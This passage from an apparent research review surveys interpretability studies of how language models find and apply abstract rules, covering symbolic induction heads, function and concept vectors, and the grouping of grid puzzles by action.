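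A classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of the first two kinds of head was over 98% accurate on fragments left out of its training. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads. The team measured ordinary induction by giving the model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice and checking which heads attended to the right earlier token. A head's score on this test correlated at only 0.11 with its score for the second step.

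The team tested 13 open models. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma models were nearly perfect when given ten examples, and they had all three kinds of head. The older GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no clear sign of symbol abstraction heads, as we would expect if the task depends on those heads.

Yang's team concludes that language models use a kind of symbolic reasoning, and the evidence is good for this task. The internal state carries over to new fragments, and changing it makes the model give the answer that fits the other rule. But the model had only two rules to choose between and two fragments to answer with, whereas a grid puzzle doesn't come with a list of possible rules or answers. The heads also kept some information about the particular fragments, so they are not perfectly abstract.

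The same three steps appeared in letter-string problems and in verbal analogies such as "rich is to poor as energetic is to what?". The important heads for ABA patterns and letter strings overlapped considerably, but those for verbal analogies were largely different. Llama therefore seems to carry out the same strategy with partly different sets of heads, rather than with a single general mechanism for finding rules.

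### When the model has the rule but still fails

A model can have the three steps and still give wrong answers on these patterns. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traced the steps in three families of models while varying the number of examples. With one example, accuracy was only 17%, but patching in states from prompts with a different number of examples raised it to 88%. With no examples, the models had no way to know the rule and accuracy was 1%, but patching raised it to 56%.

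Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, apparently another version of the same study, adds that states from the second step worked even when transferred between prompts that shared no tokens. Those states can't have carried the answer, so they probably carried the rule. The models could evidently apply the rule before they did so reliably, and more examples seem to have strengthened a weak signal.

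### The same score with and without the rule

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns, which let them control all the training data. In the unbiased data, any token could play either role. In the most biased data, half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network could then identify the rule without comparing tokens, because an example that ended in an A token always followed the ABA rule.

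Li and Webb calculated the average difference between a network's states for ABA and ABB examples. They added this difference to the network's state on new prompts and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. This "flip rate" was 98% with unbiased training data and close to zero with the most biased data. Networks trained on either dataset got nearly all the ordinary test problems right, so their test scores didn't distinguish them.

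A behavioral test could reveal the shortcut in some cases. When Li and Webb swapped the roles of the tokens, networks trained on fully biased data with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed. Networks with much larger vocabularies passed however biased their data was, so biased data makes a shortcut possible but doesn't always lead a network to learn it.

A low flip rate doesn't always mean that a network will fail on new problems, either. With 100 tokens and unbiased data, networks solved new problems well, but their flip rate was only 5%. Training them on ten rules instead of two raised the flip rate to 95%. Continuing to train long after accuracy was high also raised it sharply, so a network can switch methods during training without much change in its accuracy.

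The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. They applied the rule by gradually rearranging how they stored the two candidate tokens, until the right one was in the place where the model reads its answer. Even a plain network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100%. So a model without Yang's three kinds of head may still have the rule in another form.

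### Function vectors and concept vectors

The ABA experiments changed the tokens but kept the prompt format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) changed the format too. They tested seven relations between words, such as antonym, category and past tense, in four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They presented each relation as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

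The researchers compared two kinds of vector, each made by adding up the outputs of a few attention heads. A function vector uses the heads that most affect the answer. To find them, they replaced the examples in a prompt with pairs of unrelated words (house → cold, eagle → small), then patched in one head's output at a time from a prompt with real antonyms and checked which heads restored the right answer. A concept vector uses the heads whose states are most alike across prompts that have the same relation but different formats, whether or not those heads affect the answer.

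The two methods selected almost entirely different heads, with at most four in common between their top-20 lists in any model. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly unrelated when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. Concept vectors were much more similar across formats, though not identical.

The team then added the vectors to a model's state to see whether they steered its answers. The prompts mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, and ended with a word such as *salty*. Left alone, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to *sweet*. The table shows which token gained most when the team added an antonym vector, in percentage points:

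| Where the antonym vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | *sweet*, +56 | *sweet*, +49 |
| Open questions in French | the start of a French antonym, +31 | *sweet*, +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, +53 | *sweet*, +35 |

A multiple-choice answer such as "(d)" begins with a bracket, so this function vector carried the format along with the relation. The team chose this example, and the overall results are less clear-cut. Function vectors generally had a larger effect than concept vectors when the formats matched, but they often lost it when the formats differed. Concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects.

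Concept vectors also do little unless the prompt already contains the relation. In the same team's earlier study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, adding a function vector to Llama 3.1 70B with no examples in the prompt worked 58% of the time, compared with 2% for a concept vector. The model's most abstract state is therefore not the one that most affects its answer. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors may detect the relation while function vectors apply it, or that concept vectors may belong to a backup system, but they did not test either idea.

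This complicates the ABA results, because Yang's team found that their symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (a correlation of 0.86). Those heads ignore which tokens are in the prompt, but they may still depend on its format. If so, a model could have a rule that works for any colours when the grid is written in digits, but lose accuracy when the same grid is encoded another way. Nobody has shown that this is why scores fall on recoded puzzles, but it would fit a partial loss of accuracy better than the idea that the model has no rule.

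The earlier study also looked for "next" and "previous", which are closer to the relations in grid puzzles. Some prompts used familiar lists, such as days of the week. In others, the answer was the first letter or word before or after an asterisk. Llama 3.1 70B got 98% of the list prompts and 62% of the asterisk prompts right, but no head represented "next" or "previous" consistently across both kinds of prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best head scored 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the word relations.

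The researchers link this to the model's failures with shuffled alphabets. That is plausible, but their method can miss representations with a more complicated form. A solver also may not need one idea of "next" for both tasks. Remembering that Tuesday follows Monday is quite different from finding the letter to the right of an asterisk, even though English uses the same word for both.

### How models group grid puzzles

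Mondorf and colleagues applied the reading method to grid puzzles. Each puzzle in ConceptARC-100 has labels for its concept, layout, selector (which objects change) and action. The team recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state at the end of the third demonstration and averaged it over eight different sets of demonstrations for each puzzle.

They then measured how often puzzles with the same label were closer together than puzzles with different labels. Suppose we start from a puzzle that recolours objects, and four other puzzles lie at these made-up distances from it:

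| Puzzle | Action | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| P | Recolour | 0.2 |
| Q | Recolour | 0.5 |
| R | Remove | 0.3 |
| S | Move | 0.6 |

Pairing each recolouring puzzle (P and Q) with each of the others (R and S) gives four comparisons. P is closer than both R and S, and Q is closer than S but not R. The same-action puzzle is closer in three of the four, so the separation is 75%. If the states had nothing to do with the action, we would expect about 50%. Mondorf's team averaged this figure over all the puzzles with each label, then over the labels.

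The next table gives the results for Qwen at layer 39, where separation by action was highest, and for the task embeddings that VARC learned from the same puzzles.

| Label | Qwen3.5-27B | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

In Qwen's early layers, layout influenced the grouping most. Separation by action began at 61.6% and rose as the model processed the puzzle. Both models ended up grouping puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by ideas such as "inside and outside".

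Puzzles with the same action might just look alike, so the team repeated the measurement using only puzzles with the same kind of layout and similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. Qwen's peak fell only slightly, to 71.6%. Grouping the puzzles by such visual features alone gave about 60%. For VARC, the strictest matching made almost no difference (86.4%). These features therefore explain little of the grouping by action, though an unmeasured visual property could still contribute.

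A rule includes both an action and a selector, which determines the objects the action applies to. "Turn the objects inside the rectangle green" and "turn the objects above the line green" have the same action but different selectors, and a model that confuses them will get the grid wrong. Separation by selector was close to chance in both models. The models may still store the selector in a small part of their state that has little effect on overall distance. Researchers could check by training a classifier to identify the selector from a model's state in puzzles that share a layout and an action.

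Qwen is a reasoning model, but the team recorded its state before it had written any reasoning. The state may reflect only the general type of puzzle, and the model may work out the exact rule later or not at all. Averaging over eight sets of demonstrations probably also makes the groups look more distinct than they are in a single attempt, when the model sees only three demonstrations.

VARC's higher figure doesn't mean it understands the puzzles better than Qwen. Its embedding only has to store what the test input doesn't show, so it can mostly leave out the grid's layout, whereas Qwen's state comes from reading whole grids. VARC also solved far fewer of the test inputs than Qwen, and Deliège's team found that its embeddings can indicate the right operations even when every output grid is wrong.

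Mondorf's team notes that all of this evidence is correlational, because they didn't change the states to see whether the answers changed. They suggest shifting a puzzle's state from one group towards another, for example from "recolour" towards "remove", and checking whether the model then removes the object.

### A comparison with brain signals

Another way to read a model's states is to compare them with brain activity. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025), Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues had 25 people complete sequences of icons with patterns such as ABCDDCBA while electrodes recorded their brain signals. The researchers gave eight open language models the same problems with words in place of icons. People got 82% right, and the three largest models, with about 70 billion parameters each, got between 75% and 82%.

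All eight models grouped the sequences by pattern in their middle layers, and the more accurate models tended to group them more clearly. The researchers then checked whether patterns that a model represented similarly also produced similar signals at the front of people's heads as they looked at each icon. They describe the match as moderate, but the correlations averaged only 0.21, and none was statistically significant (p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.20). With only eight patterns to compare, even a real similarity would be hard to detect. The result is too weak to show that models and people find rules in the same way.

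### Tracing a whole grid puzzle

The best causal evidence comes from patterns of three tokens, and the evidence on full grids is correlational. Perhaps nobody has yet traced how a leading model solves a complete grid puzzle. Outsiders can't do this for commercial models, because the developers don't release the weights.

Researchers could adapt Yang's method to grids with open models. They would write two prompts that end with the same test input, such as 0 7 0 4 4 4. The demonstrations in the first would fit only "keep the largest object", and those in the second only "keep the leftmost object". They would then copy the model's state at the end of the second set of demonstrations into the first prompt. The model has not yet read the test input at that point, so the state can't contain the answer. If the output changed from 0 0 0 4 4 4 to 0 7 0 0 0 0, and copying the same state had the right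 effect on many other test rows, the state would very likely carry the rule.

If the output stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret. The model can still use the original demonstrations while it answers, and may recover the first rule from them. A reasoning model may do so many times in its written working. Researchers would have to patch the state at several points, or edit the written rule as well. Models with downloadable weights are now good enough for such an experiment. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, solves plenty of ConceptARC-100 puzzles for which there should be a rule to find.
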